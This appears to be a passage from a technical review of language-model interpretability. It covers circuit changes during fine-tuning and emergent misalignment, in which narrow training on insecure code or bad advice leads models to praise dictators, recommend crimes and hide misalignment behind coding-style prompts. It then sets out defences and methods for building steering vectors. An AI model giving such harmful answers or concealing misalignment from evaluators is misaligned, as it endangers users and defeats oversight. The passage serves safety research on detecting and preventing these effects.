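Wang, Hu and colleagues argue that such changes in connections matter more than changes in components. They fine-tuned models of 1.4 to 6.7 billion parameters on five kinds of maths problem that the models initially solved poorly. At each checkpoint, they kept the 5% of connections with the highest estimated importance as the circuit. For the three tasks in their main comparison, the circuit's connections changed two to three times as much as its components, with most of the changes in the middle layers.

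Their measure exaggerates this contrast. A component stays in the circuit as long as it keeps any important connection, so if half of its 20 connections are replaced, the connections have changed by 50% and the component by 0%. The measure also adds up changes between successive checkpoints, so a connection near the cut-off that drops out and returns counts as two changes rather than none.

Some indirect evidence suggests that it is useful to know which connections changed. When Wang, Hu and colleagues gave higher-rank adapters to the layers whose connections had changed most, average performance was 2.46% better than with standard adapters of similar total size. This helps show where training needs capacity, but not whether the new connections carry out a new algorithm.

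Reasoning training may also change how a model's activations develop over a long answer. In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) recorded activations from four pairs of base and reasoning models at the end of each sentence. They fitted a statistical model in which each sentence belongs to one of a few hidden states, and each state has its own rule for how the activations change next.

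Harrasse and colleagues report that the pattern of transitions between states became more differentiated in all four model pairs. They measure this by the average distance between a state's transition probabilities and an even spread over all states, which rose from 0.43 to 0.58 in Qwen-14B. But if a state persists with probability p and otherwise switches to any of the other K − 1 states with equal chance, this score equals p − 1/K. With the average persistence and effective number of states they report, the formula gives 0.45 and 0.60 for Qwen-14B, and it comes within 0.02 of the reported score for all eight models. The score therefore adds little evidence about which state follows which. The effective number of states rose clearly only in the two smaller Qwen pairs, and persistence rose mainly in the other two.

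Each model also wrote its own reasoning, so the hidden states may differ because the texts differ. Harrasse and colleagues found that the hidden states still differed on problems both models solved, but two correct solutions can be written very differently. Ward and colleagues avoided this confound by running both of their models on the same text.

In a more informative intervention, Harrasse and colleagues periodically nudged a base model's activations towards the transitions typical of its reasoning counterpart, and the base model solved some hard problems it had consistently failed. Its weights hadn't changed, so this result is at least as compatible with reuse as with new mechanisms. They suggest that reinforcement learning may strengthen and stabilise structure the base model already has.

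The clearest case of reorganisation comes from a more drastic kind of training, which turns a next-token model into a masked diffusion model. A masked diffusion model starts with hidden tokens and fills them in over several steps, using the text on both sides. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compares two 7-billion-parameter next-token models, Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-2, with the diffusion models trained from them, Dream and DiffuLLaMA.

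They used two tasks that a model can solve from the preceding text, indirect object identification and predicting a later year. The other two depend on the whole sequence: in Countdown, the model combines given numbers to reach a target, and in infilling, it supplies a missing passage. For each model and task, they kept the 1,000 connections with the highest estimated importance. The table gives the Jaccard index for each pair's connections and the average layer of the important components, weighted by importance, before and after diffusion training:

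| Task | Qwen2.5 and Dream: overlap | Average layer | LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA: overlap | Average layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.193 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 0.088 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Later year | 0.290 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 0.054 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | 0.008 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 0.032 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Infilling | 0.225 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 0.018 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

An overlap of 0.193 means about 324 of the 1,000 connections are the same, and an overlap of 0.008 means about 16 are. The shift in depth separates the two kinds of task better than overlap does, because infilling has a higher overlap than indirect object identification in the Qwen pair. On Countdown and infilling, the important components moved about 9 to 12 layers earlier in both pairs, and this pattern persisted when Kong, Lee and Jo kept as few as 50 connections.

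Ablation experiments support both reuse and reorganisation. Ablating the shared connections reduced accuracy on indirect object identification to 28.1%, while ablating the same number of unshared ones left it at 92.4%. Reused connections can therefore be important even when overlap is low. On Countdown, ablating the early-layer structures did more damage than ablating random or late-layer ones, so the shift to earlier layers wasn't only an artefact of the importance estimates.

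Kong, Lee and Jo analysed only problems that both models in a pair solved, about 20% of the Countdown set, so they may have missed what diffusion training added on problems that only the new model could solve. Diffusion training also simultaneously changed the objective, the data and how the model produces text. Chat and reasoning training keep next-token prediction, so they may require much less reorganisation.

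## Explaining and limiting unintended effects of narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning often changes behaviour unrelated to the training data. Some of these changes are small. Chopra, for example, reported that training on tasks unrelated to code disturbed code latents. The most worrying change is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad answers makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

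### Insecure code and its controls

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they fine-tuned chat models on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with Python code that contained a security flaw. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the dataset's makers removed comments and variable names that hinted at security, so the answers contained no explicit sign of bad intentions. Yet the fine-tuned models praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code.

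In one of the two main controls, fine-tuning on secure code did not produce broad misalignment, so training on code was not itself the cause. In the other, the user asked for the same flawed code as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. This suggests that the model learns from what the flaws imply about whoever wrote the code. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

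A judge model measures misalignment by scoring each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least about 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives Betley and colleagues' misalignment rates as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The 6% rate better indicates how far the effect spreads.

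Fine-tuning on bad advice causes broad misalignment at least as effectively as fine-tuning on bad code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, maths and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. After training on bad advice about cars, the model suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. When Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, 4% of its answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 20% to 26% after training on bad medical, legal or security advice.

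The security-course control is less reliable in small models. When Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on each version of the code, 1.8% to 5.2% of the model's answers were misaligned after training on the plain version, and 4.5% to 8.0% were after training on the security-course version.

### A persona that training amplifies

One explanation is that a model learns during pretraining to imitate many kinds of character, some of them malicious. Acting more like a malicious character makes bad advice more likely, so it would lower the loss on every example of bad advice at once. The fine-tuned model would then also express that character's other opinions, such as those about dictators.

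*Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead treats the effect as an erosion of the model's safety training. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning on bad advice made this version about as misaligned as it made the ordinary one, so the loss of safety training can't be the whole cause.

To look for the persona inside GPT-4o, they used a frozen sparse autoencoder:

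1. Train the autoencoder on middle-layer activations from pretraining text. Theirs had 2.1 million latents.
2. Run GPT-4o on 44 test prompts before and after the narrow fine-tuning, and rank the latents by how much their average activation rose.
3. Add each of the top 1,000 latents to the original model's activations. Keep those that cause the most misalignment while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent.
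4. Subtract the remaining latents from the fine-tuned models' activations, and check whether misalignment falls.

Ten latents remained. The strongest, the "toxic persona" latent, was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on prompts that try to get around safety rules by assigning the model a role. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The suppression is better evidence, because step 3 selects latents that cause misalignment when added. The rise in this latent's activation also separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

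The ten latents are related but not interchangeable. Six of them relate at least loosely to sarcasm, and their directions are more similar than those of random latents, but not identical. Advice that was obviously bad mostly activated latents for sarcasm, while subtly bad advice activated one for understatement. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehavior quite matched that of a model steered with any single latent. I therefore read "the persona direction" as shorthand for a family of directions.

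The finding extends beyond GPT-4o. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) compared four open models before and after fine-tuning and found that fine-tuning strengthened latents for sarcasm, deception and role-play jailbreaks and weakened latents for the model's identity as an assistant. Steering with single latents made up to 62% of answers from aligned models misaligned, and brought misaligned models close to their original rates of misaligned answers. In a million web documents, the latents that affected misalignment responded to stories about villains and domination, but only retraining without those stories would show whether they created the latents.

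Anthropic's persona vector method, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, finds a similar direction without an autoencoder. As Kaczér and colleagues describe it, the model answers the same questions under an "evil" system prompt and a "helpful" one. A judge model discards pairs of answers in which either prompt failed to have its effect. The persona vector is the average activation over the "evil" answers minus the average over the "helpful" ones.

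Soligo and colleagues (2025) also found a direction for emergent misalignment in smaller open models, and steering away from it reduced the misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) showed that a model can learn a direction for bad advice in one subject alone if training also penalises changes in behaviour elsewhere. But the direction for general misalignment reaches a lower loss and withstands disturbances better, so ordinary training tends to find it before the narrow one.

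### Overlap between feature directions

Minegishi and colleagues (2026) explain the effect by superposition. If the direction for a feature in the training data overlaps with the direction for a harmful feature, strengthening the first also strengthens the second. The same overlap causes interference when a network reads its features.

One gradient step is enough to derive this. Let a layer compute h = Wx, and let w_a and w_b be directions of length 1 for a feature a that the training data reward and a harmful feature b. The reading of a is w_a · h. If the loss falls at rate g as this reading rises, a step with learning rate η on the input x changes the weights by

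ΔW = ηg w_a xᵀ

On any other input y, the reading of b then changes by

w_b · (ΔW y) = ηg (w_a · w_b)(x · y)

Setting y = x shows that raising a by 1 raises b by the overlap, w_a · w_b. If the overlap is 0.3, b rises by 0.3. Perpendicular features don't affect each other, and a negative overlap makes b fall as a rises.

The last factor, x · y, matters as much as the overlap between features. The change carries over to an unrelated prompt only if the layer's input on that prompt resembles its input on the training data. It usually does to some extent, because activations share a large average component. This would also help explain the constant traces that Minder and colleagues found on unrelated text.

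The derivation covers one matrix and one training step. Over a longer run, training could push b back down if b raised the loss. This is unlikely with a dataset of programming answers, because no example involves a view on dictators.

### Where the explanations agree and differ

Both explanations assume that the model already has harmful features. They predict that narrow training makes these features more active, that subtracting them reduces the unintended effects, and that the training examples closest to them are the riskiest. Both explanations can be true, since a persona could be a cluster of overlapping directions.

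In the persona account, the harmful features grow because they help the model fit the training data, while in the overlap account they can grow without helping. Soligo and colleagues found that the general direction reaches a lower loss, which favours the persona account.

A more direct test is to stop the harmful feature from growing and see whether the model still learns the narrow task. Kaczér and colleagues came close to this by training with a persona vector, a method described below. With insecure code, broad misalignment almost vanished but misaligned answers to coding requests stayed at 51%, so the model may not have needed the evil persona to give them. With legal advice, misaligned answers within the subject also fell, from 23% to 4%, so the model may have needed the persona there. But bad legal advice is itself harmful, so a vector against evil may suppress it directly.

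Overlap alone also doesn't predict which datasets are dangerous. Nadaf measured how closely the first training step on various datasets aligned with the weight change that would make misaligned answers more likely. The cosine similarity was 0.019 for insecure code and 0.023 for harmless chat, compared with 0.000003 for a random direction. On identical code, the step was about 7% stronger without the educational framing than with it. Because these overlaps are between weight changes rather than feature directions, they don't refute Minegishi and colleagues, but they do show that a large overlap with misalignment is normal even for harmless data.

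### Filtering and diluting the data

The overlap account suggests a way to clean a dataset:

1. Find the directions of features that respond to toxic text.
2. Score each training example by how close its own features are to these directions.
3. Remove the closest examples and train on the rest.

Minegishi and colleagues removed the half of a mixed training set for Gemma-2 2B that was closest to toxic features. Misaligned outputs fell by about a third, from 87 to 57, a reduction comparable to that from filtering with a model judge. Closeness to toxic features is therefore useful for choosing which examples to remove, but the result doesn't favour the overlap account, because examples that call up a toxic persona should also be close to toxic features.

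A count of misaligned outputs gives a rude answer the same weight as a dangerous one. The count also falls if the model becomes less coherent and the judge excludes more of its answers. It doesn't measure how much of the intended task the model still learned from half the data. The geometric filter discards data and requires someone to find the toxic directions. Filtering with a judge model doesn't require access to activations, but someone has to define what counts as bad and run the judge on every example.

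The share of bad data needed to cause misalignment depends on the subject. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in fine-tuning sets of 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the examples were bad health advice, but insecure code had to reach 75%. Activation of the toxic persona latent rose at 5% bad data, when the misalignment score was still zero. Monitoring the latent could therefore give an earlier warning than asking the model questions.

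Instead of removing bad examples, developers can add good ones. Kaczér and colleagues chose them by comparing models. For each candidate answer, they calculated its loss under the aligned model, L_aligned, and its average loss under several deliberately misaligned models, L_mis:

score = (L_mis − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε)

The constant ε is small and prevents extreme scores. A high score marks an answer that a misaligned model would be unlikely to give. The method excludes refusals, which had made the trained models less coherent, and adds the highest-scoring examples to the training data, in an amount equal to 5% of that data. Across four datasets, this reduced broad misalignment in Qwen2.5-7B by an average of 94%. The method requires slightly more training and one scoring pass over the candidates with each model.

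Diluting bad data may hide misalignment instead of preventing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) mixed insecure code with examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 looked aligned in the standard test at every mixture, but it gave misaligned answers when the system prompt was about coding, and gave more of them as the share of insecure code rose. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed the same overall pattern. Tests of any of these remedies should therefore include prompts that resemble the training data.

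### Steering towards the trait during training

Preventive steering adds the unwanted trait during training and takes it away afterwards:

1. Compute the persona vector e from the model before fine-tuning.
2. During training, replace the activation h at the chosen layer with h + αe, where α is the steering strength.
3. Remove the vector when training ends.

Training pushes the weights towards the persona only because doing so lowers the loss. If the vector already supplies the persona, changing the weights in that direction lowers the loss less, so training pushes them towards it less.

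The opposite intervention, steering away from the persona during training, can increase misalignment. Nadaf reports an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026) in which it raised misalignment in a 7-billion-parameter model from 24% to 51%. Drake and Eberstadt attribute the increase to the optimiser compensating for the steering. The result comes from one training run per condition.

Kaczér and colleagues compared preventive steering with other defences. A KL penalty discourages the model's next-token probabilities from moving away from the original model's. An inoculation prompt tells the model during training that it is a malicious assistant, which applies the logic of preventive steering in words. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B trained on bad medical advice:

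| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Incoherent answers to general questions | Misaligned answers to medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 11.2% | 51.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 0.5% | 35.8% |
| Persona vector | 0.2% | 1.9% | 29.7% |
| Inoculation prompt | 9.8% | 4.8% | 52.5% |
| 5% random harmless data | 4.4% | 13.3% | 52.0% |
| 5% selected harmless data | 1.5% | 10.6% | 52.4% |

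The last column shows how much of the narrow task the model learned. A defence that stops a model from learning to give bad medical advice may also stop it from learning other unusual behaviour that a customer has good reason to train. Each row comes from a single training run.

The persona vector did no clear harm to ordinary supervised tasks, but it severely harmed reinforcement learning. On maths problems, reinforcement learning alone raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B from 66% to 91%. With the vector added at a strength of 1, accuracy stayed at 66%, and at a strength of 5 it fell to 38%. This is probably because the model learns from its own answers, which the vector makes worse. Adding harmless data didn't impede learning in this test.

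The KL penalty has a different drawback. When Kaczér and colleagues changed the meanings of the arithmetic operators, models trained with the penalty got at most 1% of problems right, compared with 30% to 38% without it. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, a real task that was also new to the model.

### Ablating the trait during training

A developer can also make the trait unavailable while the model learns. For a direction v of length 1, every forward pass in training replaces h with

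h − (h · v)v

To find the directions, Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same answer twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once with the speaker described as careful. Since the answer didn't change, the difference in activations reflected who seemed to be speaking. Four directions per subject captured most of this difference, and the sets for medicine, finance, sport and code overlapped about 650 times as much as random sets.

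Removing the persona directions throughout training on bad advice lowered broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing an equal number of random directions left it at 27.5%. The random directions probably carried much less of the activations, so part of the difference could come from removing more information with the persona directions. The persona and assistant directions had an average cosine of 0.57, so Nadaf also tested whether the ablation worked by damaging the model's general assistant behaviour. Ablation that kept the assistant direction intact also lowered misalignment to 0.0%.

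The model's score on the narrow task, giving reckless advice, fell from 0.902 to 0.000. This score came from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so anything that made the model fully aligned had to lower it. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) reported a better trade-off for their version, concept ablation fine-tuning, which reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold while preserving performance on the task.

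Removing the same directions only after training, while the model wrote its answers, was much less effective, eliminating just 36% of the misalignment. Preventing the weight updates from writing along these directions left the share of misaligned answers almost unchanged, at 26.6% compared with 26.7%. Training can apparently produce the persona through other weight changes, so a developer who blocks some changes can't assume that the persona is gone.

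### Repairing a model afterwards

Further training on good data can quickly reverse the broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on secure code after it had been trained on insecure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned, but the model was still more likely to write insecure code.

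Other models have recovered less well. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), training on harmless data lowered the average misalignment score from 70.7 to 40.8 in a model that also handles images. The score measures severity rather than a share of answers, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

Steering can also partly reverse the misalignment caused by narrow fine-tuning. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, which raised the share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Steering with an honesty vector computed before the fine-tuning lowered it to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the steering method, so the vector evidently still worked on the fine-tuned model. The steered model scored higher than the original model on a test of honesty,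 but many of its answers remained misaligned, so dishonesty was only part of the misalignment.

### Similar effects from steering alone

A model can become broadly misaligned without any change to its weights. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) found in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* that steering vectors derived from a narrow task produced harmful answers on many unrelated subjects in several model families. The effect grew with steering strength up to a point, then declined as the output degenerated. At moderate strengths, the harmful answers were often more coherent than those of fine-tuned models.

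The vectors came from the difference between a model's activations before and after narrow fine-tuning, so adding a fixed vector at each chosen layer must be able to reproduce much of fine-tuning's effect on behaviour. This fits the persona account. It also fits the overlap account, because adding a vector strengthens every feature whose direction it overlaps. The results are only partly comparable with those of Betley and colleagues, because Cao and colleagues tested mainly whether the models complied with harmful requests, whereas the original effect appeared in answers to innocent questions. Weaker refusals could explain part of Cao and colleagues' result, and other researchers have found that even random steering vectors can weaken refusals.

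## Building and applying a steering vector

Cao and colleagues took their steering vectors from the difference between a model before and after fine-tuning, but most methods compare one model's activations on two sets of texts. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) traces this approach to two methods from 2023. Activation addition subtracts the activations for one prompt from those for another and adds the result at a single token position. Contrastive activation addition averages such differences over many pairs and adds the average at every position during generation.

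Most current methods follow the same steps:

1. Collect pairs of texts that differ in the desired property and in as little else as possible.
2. Run the model on both texts of each pair, and save the activations at a chosen token position.
3. Choose a layer.
4. Compute a direction from the saved activations, usually the difference in means.
5. Decide how to change the activations with it, and at which token positions.
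6. Choose the steering strength on one set of prompts, and measure the effect on another.

### An example in three dimensions

Suppose a layer has only three dimensions and the property is a formal tone. These activations are invented:

| Pair | Formal text | Informal text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (5, 1, 2) | (1, 3, 2) | (4, −2, 0) |

The average difference is v = (3, −1, 0). Subtracting the informal average, (1, 2, 1), from the formal average, (4, 1, 1), gives the same vector.

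The third coordinate is 0 in the first pair and 2 in the second, perhaps because the pairs are about different subjects. It cancels in the subtraction because both texts in a pair share a subject. If the second informal text had been about the first pair's subject, its third coordinate might have been 0. The vector would then be (3, −1, 1), and adding it would also push the model towards the second pair's subject.

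Now take a new activation, h = (2, 2, 1), and add v at a strength of 0.5:

(2, 2, 1) + 0.5 × (3, −1, 0) = (3.5, 1.5, 1)

The change has a length of √(1.5² + 0.5²) = 1.58, which is 53% of the original activation's length of 3.

### Which texts and which token

Many researchers build a steering vector by averaging activations over texts that already show the desired behaviour. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) tested whether such texts are a good source. They steered three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters towards mentioning a subject, adopting a style, refusing, or giving nonsensical answers. The source texts contained an instruction to show the behaviour, an answer that showed it, or both. They counted a steered answer as a success only if a judge model found that it showed the behaviour and was still readable.

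| Source text | Last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question only | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Instruction, question and answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer only | 21.6% | 19.8% |

The best activations for building the vector came from the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to produce the behaviour. Taking them from the last token of an added answer instead roughly halved the success rate. Ye and colleagues conclude that steering works best with activations that prepare a behaviour, and that these differ from the ones that record it.

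The ranking is less certain than it looks in the table. Refusal and nonsense are only two of the 20 targets, but together they make up half of the score. In Qwen2.5-7B, averaging over the instruction, question and answer scored 52.7%, slightly above the last prompt token's 50.6%. Each score is also the best from a search over layers and strengths, though the last prompt token still beat the average over answers when these settings were chosen on separate questions.

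*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) found that vectors averaged over the response steered better than vectors from the end of the prompt. It used the persona vector recipe, in which the model writes its responses under contrasting prompts. The closest condition in the table, the average over instruction, question and answer, was the second best, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. Both kinds of vector are worth trying, but an average over answers without the instruction is a poor choice.

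Steering also works better when the negative examples closely match the positive ones. To steer towards dogs, Ye and colleagues wrote a prompt with an instruction and examples about dogs, followed by a question and an unfinished answer that stopped just before the word "dog". The negative example was the same question and unfinished answer without the instruction or examples. With difference in means, replacing ordinary negative examples with matched ones raised success from 60% to 86% in Gemma-2-9B, from 35% to 55% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 58% to 73% in Qwen2.5-7B.

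### Which layer

Researchers often choose a layer by convention. *Steering Awareness* (2025) steers about two-thirds of the way through the model. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) steers at layer 40, in the middle of the range where a probe was most accurate. Half of the network comes after that layer and can process the change.

High probe accuracy doesn't guarantee good steering. In the *AxBench* benchmark (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), difference-in-means vectors detected concepts equally well in layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B, but scored 0.297 for steering in layer 10 and 0.178 in layer 20.

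The differences between paired examples may be a better guide. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* measured how closely these differences agree in direction at the end of the prompt, and found that steering more often worked well at layers with high agreement. In the three-dimensional example, the two differences have a cosine of 0.89, which is high agreement. *TopoSteer* (2026) also scores layers from the geometry of the differences, and flags layers where a few outliers might dominate the score. Both methods reuse saved activations and can shorten the list of layers to try, but the researcher should make the final choice by testing steering on separate prompts.

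### Computing the direction

Difference in means needs no training and has no settings to adjust. One alternative is principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. Ye and colleagues applied it to the differences between pairs after subtracting the average difference, and got better results than with four other methods, including difference in means.

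The component can point in a quite different direction from the average. In the example, subtracting the average from the two differences leaves (−1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0), so the component lies along (1, −1, 0) instead of (3, −1, 0). It captures how the differences vary across pairs, which is useful if the pairs vary mainly in how strongly they show the property. Its sign is also arbitrary, so the researcher has to check which way it steers.

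A researcher can also train a probe to separate the two sets of texts and use its weights as the direction, or use the decoder direction of a sparse autoencoder latent. Another option is to use gradient descent to find a direction that makes the desired text more likely.

### Four ways to change the activation

Addition changes every activation by the same amount, where α is the steering strength:

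h′ = h + αv

Projection removes the part of the activation that lies along v, as Nadaf did during training. For a vector of any length, the formula is

h′ = h − ((h · v) / ‖v‖²) v

For h = (2, 2, 1) and v = (3, −1, 0), the dot product is 4 and ‖v‖² is 10. Projecting v out of h gives (2, 2, 1) − 0.4 × (3, −1, 0) = (0.8, 2.4, 1), which is at right angles to v. Projection doesn't require choosing a strength, but it can only remove a property, not add one.

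Clamping sets a latent to a fixed value c. If z is the latent's current activation and D is its decoder direction, then

h′ = h + (c − z)D

This keeps the autoencoder's reconstruction error, so only the chosen latent's contribution changes. If D = (1, 0, 0), z = 0.5 and c = 2, clamping adds 1.5 to the first coordinate. If the latent is already at 2, clamping adds nothing, whereas addition would increase it further.

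A learned low-rank edit restricts the change to a few trained directions. The rank-one version that Wu and colleagues introduced, ReFT-r1, uses a single direction w:

h′ = h + mw

Here m is the average of the k largest values of ReLU(h_t · w) over the tokens t in the text. Training adjusts w so that the edited model predicts text containing the concept, and a penalty lowers the values outside the top k. The same direction is therefore trained both to detect the concept and to produce it. After training, Wu and colleagues steered by adding a multiple of w.

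Any of these changes can apply to one token or many. *Steering Awareness* changes only the last token of the prompt, and Ye and colleagues change only the tokens the model generates. *From Behavior to Mechanism* changes every position during generation. Studies that use different positions aren't directly comparable, even if they use the same vector and strength.

### How strong

The size of the change depends on both the strength and the length of the vector. In the example, v has a length of √10 = 3.16. If it were first rescaled to length 1, it would need a strength of 1.58 instead of 0.5 to make the same change. Only some papers rescale the vector, so it is useful to report the length of the change as a share of the activation's length.

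Wu and colleagues found that stronger steering always made models follow instructions less well. In the earlier layers, very strong steering also made the concept itself less evident. Most rules therefore look for the strongest steering that does no obvious damage:

- *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) recommends first finding the strength at which the output degenerates, for instance by ignoring the prompt, and searching only below it.
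- *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) tests evenly spaced strengths and takes the largest one before performance stops rising.
- *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) starts each latent at 15 and lowers it by 1 until the text stops repeating itself, then averages the results over several prompts.

The last rule detects only repetition, so it could accept a strength at which the model is fluent but wrong. Any of these searches should also include a run at zero strength. *From Behavior to Mechanism* includes one and has the model always pick the most probable next token, so random sampling can't explain a difference between outputs.

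Changing the number of steered layers can give finer control than changing the strength. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) found that, in a method that rescales internal values, raising the scaling factor had nearly its full effect at once, while adding layers one by one increased the effect smoothly. This may not hold for methods that add a vector. Adjusting the strength won't help if the vector has the wrong effect. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites research in which some vectors did the opposite of what they were built to do.

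### Feedback between layers

Steering in one layer also changes the activations in later layers. If a vector is added in layer 10, a layer-11 vector computed from the unsteered model corrects a gap that has since changed. Sequential methods account for this by first steering the training examples in layer 10, then measuring the gap that remains in layer 11.

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, extend this with a formula that engineers use to control machines. If r_k is the remaining difference in means at layer k, the vector for that layer is

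u_k = K_p r_k + K_i (r_1 + … + r_{k−1}) + K_d (r_k − r_{k−1})

The first term corrects the current gap. The second corrects gaps that have persisted through earlier layers, and the third reduces the correction when the gap is already closing, to avoid overshooting. Suppose the gap along one direction is 2 in the first layer and 1 in the second, and the three constants are 1, 0.1 and 0.05. The correction in the second layer is then 1 + 0.2 − 0.05 = 1.15.

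This feedback happens only while the researcher builds the vectors. The gaps are averages over training examples, so every later prompt gets the same vectors. Clamping, by contrast, adjusts its correction at every token.

Nguyen and colleagues used the method to make models' text less toxic. The table shows the share of outputs that a judge model rated as toxic:

| Method | Gemma2-2B | Llama3-8B |
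|---|---|---|
| No steering | 13.4% | 15.0% |
| Difference in means, each layer computed separately | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Difference in means, computed sequentially | 3.2% | 5.1% |
| Full controller | 2.9% | 4.4% |

Most of the gain over separate vectors comes from computing the vectors sequentially. The controller adds no more than the uncertainty that Nguyen and colleagues report for its score, 0.6 points for Gemma and 0.8 for Llama. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 53.1% to 51.3% in Gemma and from 65.3% to 64.5% in Llama.

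### Steering only selected dimensions

A steering vector usually changes every dimension of a layer. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, change at most 100 dimensions in the whole model. For each dimension, they calculate the share of pairs in which its value is higher in the positive example than in the negative one, and the share in which it is lower. The larger share is the dimension's score. For example, a dimension that is higher in the positive example in 90 of 100 pairs scores 0.9.

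They then multiply each selected value x_i by 1 + γ_i, where γ_i is α times the score if the dimension is usually higher in positive examples and −α times the score if it is usually lower.

Across five tests of common sense and arithmetic, this gave better average accuracy than contrastive activation addition, which changes thousands of dimensions:

| Model | No steering | Contrastive activation addition | Selected feed-forward dimensions |
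|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 56.0% | 58.5% | 61.3% |
| Gemma2-9B | 78.2% | 81.1% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.6% | 80.6% | 81.5% |

The choice of dimensions matters. In Gemma, randomly chosen dimensions reached only 79.1%, while those chosen by the size of their activation difference reached 83.1%. The counting rule therefore adds less than a percentage point over choosing by size.

The counts are unreliable with too few pairs. With ten pairs, a dimension unrelated to the task has a 2 in 1,024 chance of a perfect score, so about 8 of 4,096 such dimensions would get one by luck.

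The multiplication can also push a value the wrong way. If a dimension averages −1 in positive examples and −2 in negative ones, it counts as higher in the positives, so the method multiplies it by more than 1. A value of −1 then becomes more negative, which moves it toward the negative examples. The good results suggest this is not a serious problem on these tasks, but a researcher can easily check the signs first.

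Changing fewer dimensions doesn't mean affecting fewer features, because single dimensions are often polysemantic.

### AxBench

Before AxBench, researchers tested most steering methods on a few hand-picked behaviours, which made the methods hard to compare. AxBench tests them on 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. The concepts come from automated labels of sparse autoencoder latents. For each concept, the supervised methods can train on 72 texts that contain it and 72 that don't.

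The steered model then answered ordinary instructions, and a judge model separately scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction, and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero. An answer with scores of 2, 1 and 1 gets 3 / (1/2 + 1 + 1) = 1.2. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength for each concept on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

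| Method | Average score (0–2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a learned low-rank edit of activations | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning all weights (20 concepts, smaller model only) | 0.676 |
| Low-rank adapter on the weights (LoRA) | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a learned rank-one edit | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder latent | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 |

Prompting was the best method on average, mainly because of its wide lead in the larger model, where it scored about 1.07 and the rank-one edit scored at most 0.630. In layer 10 of the smaller model, prompting scored 0.698 and the rank-one edit scored 0.633.

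The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering. A direction that is useful for detecting a concept may therefore do little to produce it. The rank-one edit and difference in means both steer by adding a multiple of one vector, so most of the difference in their steering performance must come from the choice of direction.

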